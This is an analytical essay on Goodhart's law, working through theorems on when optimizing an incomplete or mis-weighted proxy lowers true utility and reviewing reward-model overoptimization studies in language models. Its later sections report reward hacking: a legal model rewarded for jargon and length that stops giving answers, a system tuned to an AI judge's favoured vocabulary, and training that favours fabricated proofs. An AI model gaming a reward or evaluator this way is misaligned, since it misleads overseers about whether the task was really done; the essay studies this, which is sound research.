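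The critics argue that each attribute the proxy includes makes it harder to raise the proxy by neglecting the attributes it leaves out. If the clinic's bonus also depended on patient satisfaction, skipping the questions might cost the nurses more than it earned them, unless they could do it without patients noticing. On this view, an optimizer can safely pursue a proxy that is good enough, but the standard for "good enough" rises with the optimizer's ability. The critics don't claim to know whether proxies improve faster than that standard rises, which is an empirical question.

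A related complaint is that the model assumes its conclusion. Because utility and resource use both increase with every attribute, every omitted attribute competes with the proxy for resources. This competition is needed for the proof that an optimizer which settles down leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum. In the clinic where the nurses always ask their questions, the optimizer can't reduce the follow-up in an appointment, so the proof doesn't apply. An optimizer that gains nothing by lowering an attribute might leave it at any level, depending on what is easiest.

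Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the assumption, writing that the resource limit "forces an agent to make tradeoffs". Their result applies only once those trade-offs bind, and the objection is about how often and how soon they do. Some critics suspect that the assumption is false more often than it is true, but nobody in this exchange has counted cases. For a particular optimizer, one can ask whether lowering an omitted attribute would free anything it could use to raise its proxy. At the clinic, lowering one would have freed nothing useful until the nurses thought of skipping the questions.

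### When true utility outruns the proxy

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong accepts that optimizing any proxy raises true utility less than optimizing true utility directly would, but argues that true utility doesn't have to decline. For some pairs of proxy and true utility, strongly optimizing the proxy makes true utility grow faster.

To construct such a pair, he starts with a proxy P and a true utility V that do show the usual rise and fall, then defines a second true utility, V′ = 2P − V. If V = xy and P = 6x + 4, P equals V at the clinic's start and initially rises at the same rate.

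| Appointments x | Proxy P | V = xy | V′ = 2P − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 34 | 25 | 43 |
| 8 | 52 | 16 | 88 |
| 10 | 64 | 0 | 128 |

Once V starts to fall, V′ rises more than twice as fast as the proxy. Someone replying to the post calls this cheating, because V′ has the proxy built into it. Armstrong answers that the relation is symmetrical, since V is also 2P − V′. Someone who expects a fall must therefore know something specific about human values, beyond the fact that P is a proxy. Diminishing marginal utility under a shared resource limit is one such fact. In this example, V′ also gives phone calls a marginal utility of −x, so it treats every call as harmful, which is a reason to dismiss it.

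Armstrong gives a more natural case, in which the proxy is an increasing, concave function of true utility. If true utility is V and the proxy is ln V, each further unit of the proxy corresponds to a larger gain in V than the one before. But a commenter on the post points out that an agent maximizing ln V acts exactly as one maximizing V would, unless outcomes are uncertain. The proxy ranks every state correctly and differs only in scale, so this version of the reverse problem doesn't change where true utility peaks.

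Another of Armstrong's examples does change the ranking. Someone who cares about average welfare uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. This proxy doesn't completely ignore anyone, because anyone who loses enough becomes the worst off, but maximizing it can still lower the average. Suppose two patients have welfare levels of 2 and 8, and each unit the first gains takes three from the second. The proxy is highest when both are at 3.5, which lowers the average from 5 to 3.5.

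The same commenter suggests V = x² + y, with x alone as the proxy. On the clinic's budget line, V rises from 12 at two hours of appointments to 30 at five and 100 at ten. If the clinic started with no appointments, V would first dip slightly, from 10 to 9.75. The commenter compares this to a game with a beginner's strategy and an expert's strategy. A player who practises only the expert's strategy neglects the beginner's, but this matters less as the player improves.

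## When a fall below the starting point is guaranteed

Optimizing a proxy past the peak of true utility leaves the world worse off than at the start only if it continues past the break-even point. Whether it does depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing a proxy always pushes true utility below its starting value, or below any other given level.

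### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Their Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that increases with every attribute it counts. If the world settles into a final state while the robot optimizes such a proxy, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose no rule protects the phone calls, and the nurses maximize the appointment count by spending nine hours on appointments and one on calls. They could still replace half an hour of calls with appointments, which would raise the count, so nine hours wasn't the maximum. In general, lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources, because the cost function increases with every attribute. Because the cost function is also continuous, those resources allow a small increase in some proxied attribute. That increase raises the proxy, and the loss in the omitted attribute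 doesn't affect it.

This argument doesn't use true utility, so the theorem doesn't depend on diminishing marginal utility. Neth points out that people needn't value the proxied attribute. Suppose they care only about x, and somebody optimizes y because the two have usually been correlated. If x and y compete for resources, pushing y to its maximum drives x to its floor. Neth offers this as an explanation of why correlations disappear under optimization. He also stresses that the theorem concerns only the long run. How soon the omitted attributes reach their floors depends on the path the optimizer takes, which the model doesn't specify.

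### The compactness condition

Whether it is bad for the omitted attributes to reach their floors depends on true utility. Theorem 2 requires that, for every level u, the states that the resource limit allows and that have true utility of at least u form a *compact* set when the floors are ignored. A compact set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Someone who keeps changing the world in one direction will therefore either run out of resources or end up with true utility below u.

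If the condition holds, then for any u, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, provided that the floor under one of the omitted attributes is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call such a problem *u-costly*. (If the proxy only keeps returning towards its highest value without settling there, true utility keeps returning to about u or lower.)

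Neth's example with happiness x and beauty y illustrates the proof. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x. Let u be 6. Among the feasible states with true utility of at least 6, the one with the most happiness has x = 4 and y = 2. An optimizer that can push beauty below 2 will do so, because this frees resources for more happiness. Happiness then exceeds 4, so true utility must be below 6, and it stays there because returning to 6 would mean giving up happiness.

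The general proof has the same steps. A continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum, so some state has the highest proxy value among feasible states worth at least u. If the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough, the robot can lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise a proxied one. The new state has a higher proxy value than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that maximizes the proxy eventually passes this proxy value.

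The converse also holds. If the set of feasible states worth at least u isn't compact for some u, some attribute can be arbitrarily high or low within that set. When the attribute can rise without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make it the whole proxy. If it can only fall without limit, they omit it and build a proxy from the other attributes that rises as the omitted one falls. In both cases they construct a path along which the proxy climbs towards its highest value while true utility keeps returning to u or higher, although it may dip below u in between.

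This shows only that some incomplete proxy avoids the guaranteed loss. Others may still greatly reduce true utility. In Neth's linear example, true utility is x + 2y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5. The condition fails because the states (−6, 5), (−16, 10) and so on are all feasible and all worth 4. Optimizing y alone does no harm, wherever the floors are. But optimizing x alone brings true utility to 5 plus the floor of y, which is −95 if that floor is −100.

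Theorem 2 covers every incomplete proxy at once, so it is more than a collection of bad examples. If the condition holds and the floors are low enough, choosing different attributes for the proxy can't prevent the loss. The proof is short, and one NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper thought the theorem came close to restating its own condition: moving arbitrarily far must lower utility without limit, unless one can move arbitrarily far without that happening. Another reviewer found it obvious that omitting attributes can lead to large losses.

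### Where diminishing sensitivity comes in

Proposition 1 gives three requirements that together imply the compactness condition. Each attribute's sensitivity (its marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost) must never increase as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. True utility and the cost function must each be a sum with a separate term for each attribute. The marginal cost of every attribute must stay above some fixed positive number.

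The utility function U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y) meets all three if x + y ≤ 10 and both attributes can be negative. The marginal utilities are e^(−x) and e^(−y), and each unit of either attribute uses one unit of resource. As an optimizer moves resources from y to x, true utility rises from −0.14 at x = 2 and y = 8 to −0.01 at the even split. It then falls back to −0.14 at y = 2, to −1 at y = 0, and to about −148 at y = −5.

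The proof follows a straight line from any starting state. If no attribute falls along the line, the resources eventually run out, because every unit of an attribute costs at least the fixed minimum. Any line that stays feasible must therefore lower some attributes. Far enough along it, there are two numbers, a and b, with a larger than b, such that every falling attribute has a sensitivity above a and every rising one has a sensitivity below b. Each unit of resource that moves from a falling attribute to a rising one then lowers true utility by at least a − b. Since the falling attributes keep releasing resources at no less than a steady rate, the loss grows without limit. In the example, once x has reached 6 and y has fallen to 4, the two sensitivities are about 0.002 and 0.018, so every further unit lowers true utility by at least 0.016. (The actual fall is much faster, because the gap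 keeps widening.)

Diminishing sensitivity matters at only one step of the argument, where a must be larger than b. With constant sensitivities, a is larger than b only if the optimizer happens to raise the less sensitive attribute, so under linear utility some proxies are ruinous and others are harmless. If the sensitivity of every attribute tends to zero as the attribute grows, a eventually exceeds b whichever attributes the proxy contains.

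For this to work, it's enough that the sensitivity of the rising attributes shrinks towards zero while that of the falling ones stays the same or increases. Strictly diminishing marginal utility isn't enough without that limit of zero. Suppose the marginal utility of a proxied attribute falls from 3 towards 2, while that of an omitted attribute rises from 0.5 towards 1 as people lose it, and both use the same resources per unit. Every unit that the optimizer shifts from the omitted attribute to the proxied one then raises true utility by more than 1, however low the omitted attribute's floor is.

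The NeurIPS reviewer who was unimpressed by Theorem 2 also objected to the requirement that utility and cost be sums, calling it "an incredibly strong assumption". Only Proposition 1 needs this assumption. It ensures that an attribute's sensitivity depends only on its own level, so interactions such as those between appointments and follow-up calls can't invalidate the comparison of a and b. The reviewer also wondered whether the results were just the case of linear utility in distorted units. This is true of Proposition 1, because a change of units can move all the curvature into the resource limit.

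A change of units also repairs a gap in the proof. The proof checks only straight lines, which in general isn't enough to show that a set is bounded. For example, every straight line from the bottom of a parabola leaves the curve, but the curve is unbounded. If we measure each attribute by the resources it uses, the feasible states worth at least u form a convex set, and a closed convex set is bounded if every straight line from one of its points eventually leaves it.

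The three requirements are sufficient but not necessary. The happiness and beauty example violates the minimum marginal cost requirement, because 2ʸ becomes almost flat when y is far below zero, but it still meets the compactness condition.

### Too weak and too strong

The compactness condition does not take the floors into account, and Theorem 2 does so only by assuming that one of them is low enough. Neth argues that the condition is therefore too weak to explain why proxies fail, because the actual floors may be high. In his example, the floor under beauty is 0, so optimizing for happiness always ends with a true utility of about 4.25. The next table shows how low the floor would have to be for true utility to end below its starting point.

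| Starting x and y | True utility at the start | A loss requires a floor under beauty below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −4.32 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | −0.26 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 |

The compactness condition holds in all three rows, but with a floor of 0, only the start from 3 and 3 ends in a loss. From 2 and 2, as Neth puts it, "the lower bound rescues us." The thresholds in the last column are the break-even levels of beauty once all resources are in use. So the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough for a loss if the attribute can fall below its break-even level.

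Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that is bounded below. If utility can never drop below −10, for example, then the feasible states worth at least −10 are all the states within the resource limit, and without floors these stretch to infinity. Yet proxies can surely do harm even when there's a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth makes the point by rescaling true utility to σ(x + y) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, true utility still rises at first, from 0.998 to nearly 0.999, and then falls to 0.986. But the compactness condition now fails. Neth adds that decision theorists have independent reasons to avoid unbounded utility functions, which cause problems for choices under uncertainty.

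This second objection applies more to the statement of Theorem 2 than to its proof. The condition must hold for every u because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell want to prove that the loss is unlimited, which is impossible with a bounded utility function. But the part of the proof that derives the loss works with one level of utility at a time. Showing that the world ends up worse than it started requires a compact set only for the starting level, and the rescaled example meets that weaker requirement. The first objection remains, because the floor still has to be low enough.

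### Balance instead of compactness

Neth proposes replacing compactness with conditions that take the floors as given. Minimal Balance requires the best states to keep some omitted attribute above its floor, but it doesn't rule out an improvement on the starting state. To rule that out, Neth introduces *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the start.

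By Theorem 1, the optimizer ends in a state where all omitted attributes are at their floors, and by Actual Balance any such state is worse than the starting one. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as the start and so can't have all omitted attributes at their floors.

Both conditions can be applied to the earlier examples. The proxy is x throughout.

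| Example | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | True utility at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness and beauty, from 2 and 2 | holds | fails | 4 | 4.25 |
| Happiness and beauty, from 3 and 3 | holds | holds | 6 | 4.25 |
| Logarithmic clinic, at least three hours of calls | holds | fails | 2.77 | 3.04 |
| Logarithmic clinic, at least one hour of calls | holds | holds | 2.77 | 2.20 |
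| Square-root clinic | holds | holds | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| 12 ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), which never turns | fails | fails | 15.38 | 28.77 |

In the square-root clinic, U = √x + √y, and true utility without calls is at most √10, or about 3.16. Any split of all ten hours that includes some of each activity gives more, because U² = 10 + 2√(xy). The bonus therefore leaves the clinic worse off from every such starting split, even though true utility can never drop below zero. But if the nurses start with two hours of each activity and six idle hours, true utility is only 2.83, so Actual Balance fails and the clinic ends up better off.

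In the example where true utility never turns downward, the best state has no phone calls, so both conditions fail and the bonus does no harm. The compactness condition does hold there if hours can be negative, which the formula allows down to −1. Even then, the clinic would end up below its starting utility only if the minimum hours of calls were within a millionth of an hour of −1. Nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on calls, so Theorem 2 does not apply to the real clinic.

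Rescaling affects these conditions less than it affects compactness. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Neth therefore thinks people can accept either condition without believing that goodness comes in measurable amounts.

To make Minimal Balance plausible, Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The omitted attributes are the people whom nobody represents, and a fair bargain wouldn't leave all of them with nothing. His example for Actual Balance is a university department that rewards the number of papers it publishes. Publishing many more papers might make up for a slight loss in their significance, but if the department gave up significance altogether, no number of papers would make its research as successful as it is now. More broadly, he thinks the world is already somewhat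 well rounded, often for reasons we don't fully understand.

Actual Balance is so close to its own conclusion that anyone who doubts that a bonus will end badly can doubt Actual Balance for the same reasons. But it does reduce the dispute to a single comparison, between the present clinic and the best possible clinic without phone calls. That comparison is the difficult part. For example, few people would guess that the clinic that never turns does best without any calls.

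Actual Balance can hold without diminishing marginal utility, and it doesn't guarantee that true utility rises before it falls. In the linear clinic where calls are worth twice as much as appointments, Actual Balance holds, and true utility falls from the first step.

### Proxies that name every attribute

The results so far concern proxies that leave out some attributes. Cross and colleagues use the term *tradeoff proxy* for an objective that, like the restaurant agent's, counts every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rate. Every point on a bounded frontier is optimal for some tradeoff proxy, so some tradeoff proxy leads to the worst point on the frontier.

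Suppose the nurses in the square-root clinic start with two hours of appointments and eight of calls, and their bonus rewards 3√x + √y. This counts both activities but gives appointments three times their proper weight. The nurses move time to appointments until they spend nine hours on them and one on calls. True utility first rises from 4.24 to 4.47, then falls to 4.00, below where it started. If the bonus gave appointments only twice their proper weight, the nurses would stop when true utility returned to its starting value. A bonus of 2x + y, with no diminishing returns, would make them give up calls entirely and reach the worst point on the frontier, as a bonus that ignores calls would.

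The general proof starts from any point on the frontier. Because the point is on the frontier, no other feasible state is at least as good in every attribute. Cross and colleagues can therefore draw a surface that touches the feasible states only at that point, with all the others on its lower side. They then construct an objective that rises with every attribute and is constant on the surface. The chosen point is the only feasible state that maximizes this objective, so a sufficiently powerful optimizer ends up there. The proof doesn't use diminishing marginal utility, so it also holds when true utility is linear.

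Naming every attribute still provides some protection. An agent with a tradeoff proxy always ends up on the frontier, leaving no slack, and the worst point on the frontier is usually far from the worst feasible state. In the clinic, ten hours of appointments and no calls is still better than five hours of appointments and no calls. The two worst states can coincide only if every other feasible state has more of one attribute and less of another than that state does. A feasible region shaped like a tilted rhombus can have such corners, but Cross and colleagues consider this unnatural.

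They also examine a test of alignment that offers no such protection, because it requires only that the agent and the humans agree about most states. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings, one of which causes a crash. The agent values the other three settings exactly as the humans do, but rates the crash as the best outcome. The agent passes any test that tolerates disagreement about a quarter of the states, yet it will cause the crash if it is a powerful enough optimizer.

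Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee covers every incomplete proxy when their conditions hold. Cross and colleagues show only that a harmful tradeoff proxy exists, and they say they don't know how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives an agent might acquire. A natural choice is to give simpler objectives a higher probability, but simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe them. Choosing a suitable language can make the probability of any particular objective almost as high or as low as one likes.

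## Rise-and-fall curves in trained AI systems and what causes them

The clinic's curves follow from assumptions about utility and resources. Researchers have measured rise-and-fall curves in language models, but several other causes can produce nearly the same shape.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Developers often train a language model with the help of a *reward model*, a second network that scores each response by predicting how much people would like it. The reward model is a proxy, and checking it against real people throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of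 the gold model's comparisons between two responses. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point.

Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model to make it more likely to write responses with high proxy scores. For both methods, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also gave the shopping agent's losses, to measure how far the responses had moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10.0 for 60,000.

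If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model, and R is zero at the start. R peaks, where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, but the proxy score keeps rising past both points.

The formulas also put the break-even point at twice the peak's d for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak's d for reinforcement learning. Divergence is d squared, so the break-even divergence is four times the peak's for best-of-n and about 7.4 times the peak's for reinforcement learning. Reaching it with best-of-n takes a very large number of samples, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak came at a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples, breaking even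 would take about 24 million. On this formula, someone using best-of-n can easily pass the peak but will hardly ever end up below the starting point.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 samples. Larger proxy models and more training data both led to higher gold scores and a smaller fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

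Both formulas are strictly concave in d, like true utility in the logarithmic clinic, but Gao and colleagues found them by trying out different curves, not by deriving them from anyone's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. The best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results don't clearly favour either one.

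Gao and colleagues optimized language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the results only partly match the clinic example. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, just as a clinic that already divides its time well gains less from the bonus. But such a clinic also peaks after a smaller change, whereas both language models peaked at almost the same divergence from their starting points. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, since they tested only two sizes and nobody knows how divergence would convert to nurse hours.

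### Selecting the best of many responses

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied which curves selection can produce. Suppose we rank all the responses a model might write by proxy score, from percentile 0 to percentile 1, and let r(u) be the true reward at percentile u. The best of n responses falls at percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true reward is

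f(n) = ∫ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Their theorem states that f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so its slope crosses zero at most once. The true reward must be bounded and non-negative. Stronger selection must also shift probability towards higher percentiles, in the sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with u. The last condition is that the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with n must rise with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions on the density.

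They then predict the shape of f from how true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy ranking.

| Expected true reward as n grows | True reward near the lowest proxy scores | True reward near the highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Only rises | rising | rising |
| Rises, then falls | rising | falling |
| Falls, then rises | falling | rising |
| Only falls | falling | falling |

Strict concavity allows three of these shapes along a budget line but rules out a fall followed by a rise.

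The theorem is too broad as stated. Let true reward at proxy percentile u be r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which always lies between 0 and 1. It climbs to 0.70 at the 77th percentile, drops to 0.28 at the 97th and climbs to 1 at the top. Because r rises at both ends, f should only rise according to the table. But f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100), which rises, falls and rises again.

| Samples n | 1 | 4 | 26 | 100 | 1,000 |
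|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function it averages changes with n. Integrating by parts gives a version that does hold:

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) uⁿ ln(1/u) du

The slope of f is thus a weighted sum of the slopes of r, with positive weights that shift towards the top of the ranking as n grows. As a result, f can change direction fewer times than r, but not more. If true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking, expected true reward also changes direction at most once. If best-of-n makes responses worse, true reward must already fall somewhere along the proxy ranking, but the theorem doesn't show why.

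In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built in the cause of the decline. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made true reward fall as the proxy rose. When they did this to the top 5 per cent, a softer selection rule beat best-of-n by 10 per cent from about 50 samples onwards. An advantage at 50 samples makes sense because the best of n responses lands in the top 5 per cent with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for 14 samples and 92 per cent for 50.

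They also ran a more realistic test based on Gao and colleagues' design, using an established reward model as the gold standard. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. Where higher proxy scores went with lower true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

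### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but gave no credit for correct answers. During training, the proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. They also tracked a true reward, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and it stayed close to zero throughout. Yet the model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent.

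Both measures are accurate. Before training, the model answered 90 per cent of the test questions, 50 per cent correctly and 40 per cent wrongly, for a true reward of 0.10 per question. After training, it answered only 10.9 per cent, 7.2 per cent correctly and 3.7 per cent wrongly, for a true reward of about 0.035. Under this scoring, a model that is barely better than chance loses almost nothing by not answering, because its wrong answers nearly cancel its correct ones. Whether the curve is flat or collapses depends on how bad one considers a wrong answer compared with no answer.

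Neither measure shows the initial rise. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent after 15 of the 476 training steps to 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45.

The likely cause is a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. Responses averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and 250 in its second half. The instructions told the model to put its answer last, so a response that reached the limit could end before giving the answer. Sahoo and Shenk couldn't tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of tokens. They trained it only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

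*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI judge that graded a system's explanations of the defects it found. A revised prompt got the system to use vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. Wahi also notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it never does harm. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't by itself determine how true utility changes as the proxy is pushed up.

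### Errors in a learned proxy

A reward model can misjudge a response even if it leaves out nothing people value. Gao and colleagues show that some kinds of error can't explain their curves. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy. It rises more slowly than the proxy because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high noise.

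They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. They add that a proxy might also leave out a feature that matters, which they compare to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, since a bigger reward model might make smaller errors or take more features into account.

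Independent errors in a measure can cause true quality to fall if extreme errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) modeled a measure as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and examined how average true quality changes as selection on the measure becomes stricter.

| True quality | Error | Average true quality under stricter selection |
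|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | rises, then stays level |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | rises, then falls |

Suppose a candidate's measured score m is well above 1, the highest possible quality. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error of m − 1 to get this score, and a candidate of quality 0 needs an error of m. If errors are exponential, the smaller error is more likely than the larger one by the same factor at every m, so a higher score gives no further information about quality. If errors follow a power law with exponent 3.5, the factor is (m/(m − 1))^3.5, which is 11.3 at a score of 2, 1.4 at 11 and 1.04 at 101. An extremely high score is therefore almost entirely error, and the average quality of the candidates who have one falls back towards 0.5, the average of the whole pool.

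El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the measure and true quality have a correlation of ρ, the smallest fraction of candidates one can safely select is about √(1/ρ² − 1). That is nearly half of candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

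Errors that are independent of quality can't push average quality below its starting level, however heavy their tails. If every candidate's error comes from the same distribution, a better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given threshold. The candidates who clear it are therefore, on average, at least as good as the original pool. The same argument covers best-of-n and any other rule that favours higher scores. Average quality can fall below its starting level only if errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors and true quality falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

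The clinic is also a case of dependent error. If the bonus scores appointments by their utility u(x), while true utility is u(x) + v(y), then the error is −v(y), which grows as calls disappear and patients become worse off. This is why true utility in the logarithmic version of the clinic can fall below its starting value. Measuring such a fall would rule out independent error as the whole explanation, but it wouldn't show that the cause was an omitted attribute with diminishing marginal utility. A reward model that overrates long answers could also produce it.

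*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an account that overlaps with omission. It describes a reward model as a compressed version of what people want, in which quite different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Training then favours fabrication because it earns the score with less computation. Effort spent on validity could instead go into raising the score, so validity competes with the proxy much as phone calls compete with appointments. But the same reasoning would hold if every unit of validity were worth the same, because it depends only on validity taking effort and going unrewarded.

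### Edges of the feasible set

True utility can also fall without any learned error and with constant marginal utility. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that move between a finite number of states. An agent's expected return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The return is linear in these frequencies because it is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward.

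The frequencies an agent can achieve form a *polytope*, a many-sided solid with flat faces. An optimizer that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest starts out in a straight line through the interior. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, true reward rises along this line. When the optimizer reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. That new direction may lower true reward. The optimizer may reach many faces, and true reward could start to fall at any of these turns.

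The same thing happens in two dimensions at a clinic with idle time. Suppose nurses spend x hours on appointments and y hours on calls, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is 2x + y. They start with one hour of appointments, one of calls and eight idle. The proxy rises fastest if they add two hours of appointments for every hour of calls. They reach the ten-hour limit at about 6.3 hours of appointments and 3.7 of calls, by which point true utility has risen from 3 to about 13.7. After that, they can raise the proxy only by replacing calls with appointments, and true utility falls to 10 once all ten hours go to appointments. As in the earlier example, the nurses fill idle hours before cutting calls, but here the proxy includes both attributes with the wrong weights.

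*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures how often such falls occur in grid mazes, a walk along a cliff, decision trees and randomly generated environments. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a second randomly drawn reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Falls were more likely when the proxy pointed further away from the true reward and when optimization was stronger. The percentage depends on which environments and blends were tested, so it isn't an estimate for language models. But rises and falls were fairly common in these experiments, even though their design rules out diminishing marginal utility.

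A polytope with very many faces looks like a smoothly curved solid, so this explanation belongs with those in which the proxy gets harder to raise. Each time the optimizer turns onto a new face, it has to move farther through the space of frequencies to gain another unit of proxy.

### How to identify diminishing marginal utility

To show that diminishing marginal utility causes a particular rise and fall, researchers would have to measure each omitted attribute separately during optimization. They would have to show that the attribute falls because the optimizer uses its resources for the proxy, and that each unit of the attribute becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. They would also have to record how many resources each unit takes, because an increase in that amount can produce the same curve.

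Gao and colleagues report a single gold score, as do Khalaf and colleagues in their realistic test. A single score can show that quality fell but not which attribute disappeared. Scoring the same responses separately for accuracy, clarity and length might show what was lost by optimizing the proxy.

Sahoo and Shenk come closer. They measured an omitted attribute, the share of responses that contain an answer, which fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. Their training logs also suggest a shared resource, the 256 tokens. But accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. If the share of answers that are right stays the same, each lost answer lowers accuracy by the same amount, so marginal utility is constant. The closest match is therefore the linear version of the clinic example with idle hours. The idle hours correspond to spare tokens, which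 longer responses use up before they start to crowd out the answer. There was no reason to expect accuracy to rise at first, because it doesn't reward length.

Varying the token limit would test this, as Sahoo and Shenk suggest. If the trained model collapsed because it ran out of tokens, it should start answering again with a limit of, say, 1,000. If it has learned not to commit to an answer, a higher limit won't help. More generally, if attributes compete for a resource, adding more of it should delay the turning point. More training data should help a reward model that makes errors, but it can't fix a bonus that excludes phone calls by design.

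Training a language model on several rewards at once would make it easier to measure the attributes. Researchers could fix the length of the responses, score them separately for accuracy, clarity, completeness and tone, train on only two of the four scores, and watch the other two fall. But if they defined true utility as the sum of the four scores, they would learn nothing about diminishing marginal utility, because each score would have a constant marginal utility. Any bend in the utility curve would have to come from costs, as in the content recommender. To test for diminishing marginal utility, they would need to show people responses from several stages of training and ask how much clarity they would give up for a little more accuracy at each stage.

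Experimenters could instead build diminishing returns into a task, for example by giving an AI agent a reward equal to the sum of the square roots of two stocks it manages. They would then know the exact value of each stock and could test whether an agent told to raise one stock depletes the other. The experiment would not show whether the things people value have diminishing returns outside it.

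When a factory pays workers by the piece and also inspects quality, its customers' losses are real, so the managers could check whether the tenth defect per hundred items costs customers more than the first. But piece-rate pay may also make people work harder, and the extra effort acts like slack. The managers would have to record total effort as well as output and defects, or they could mistake the end of the slack for the effect of diminishing marginal utility.

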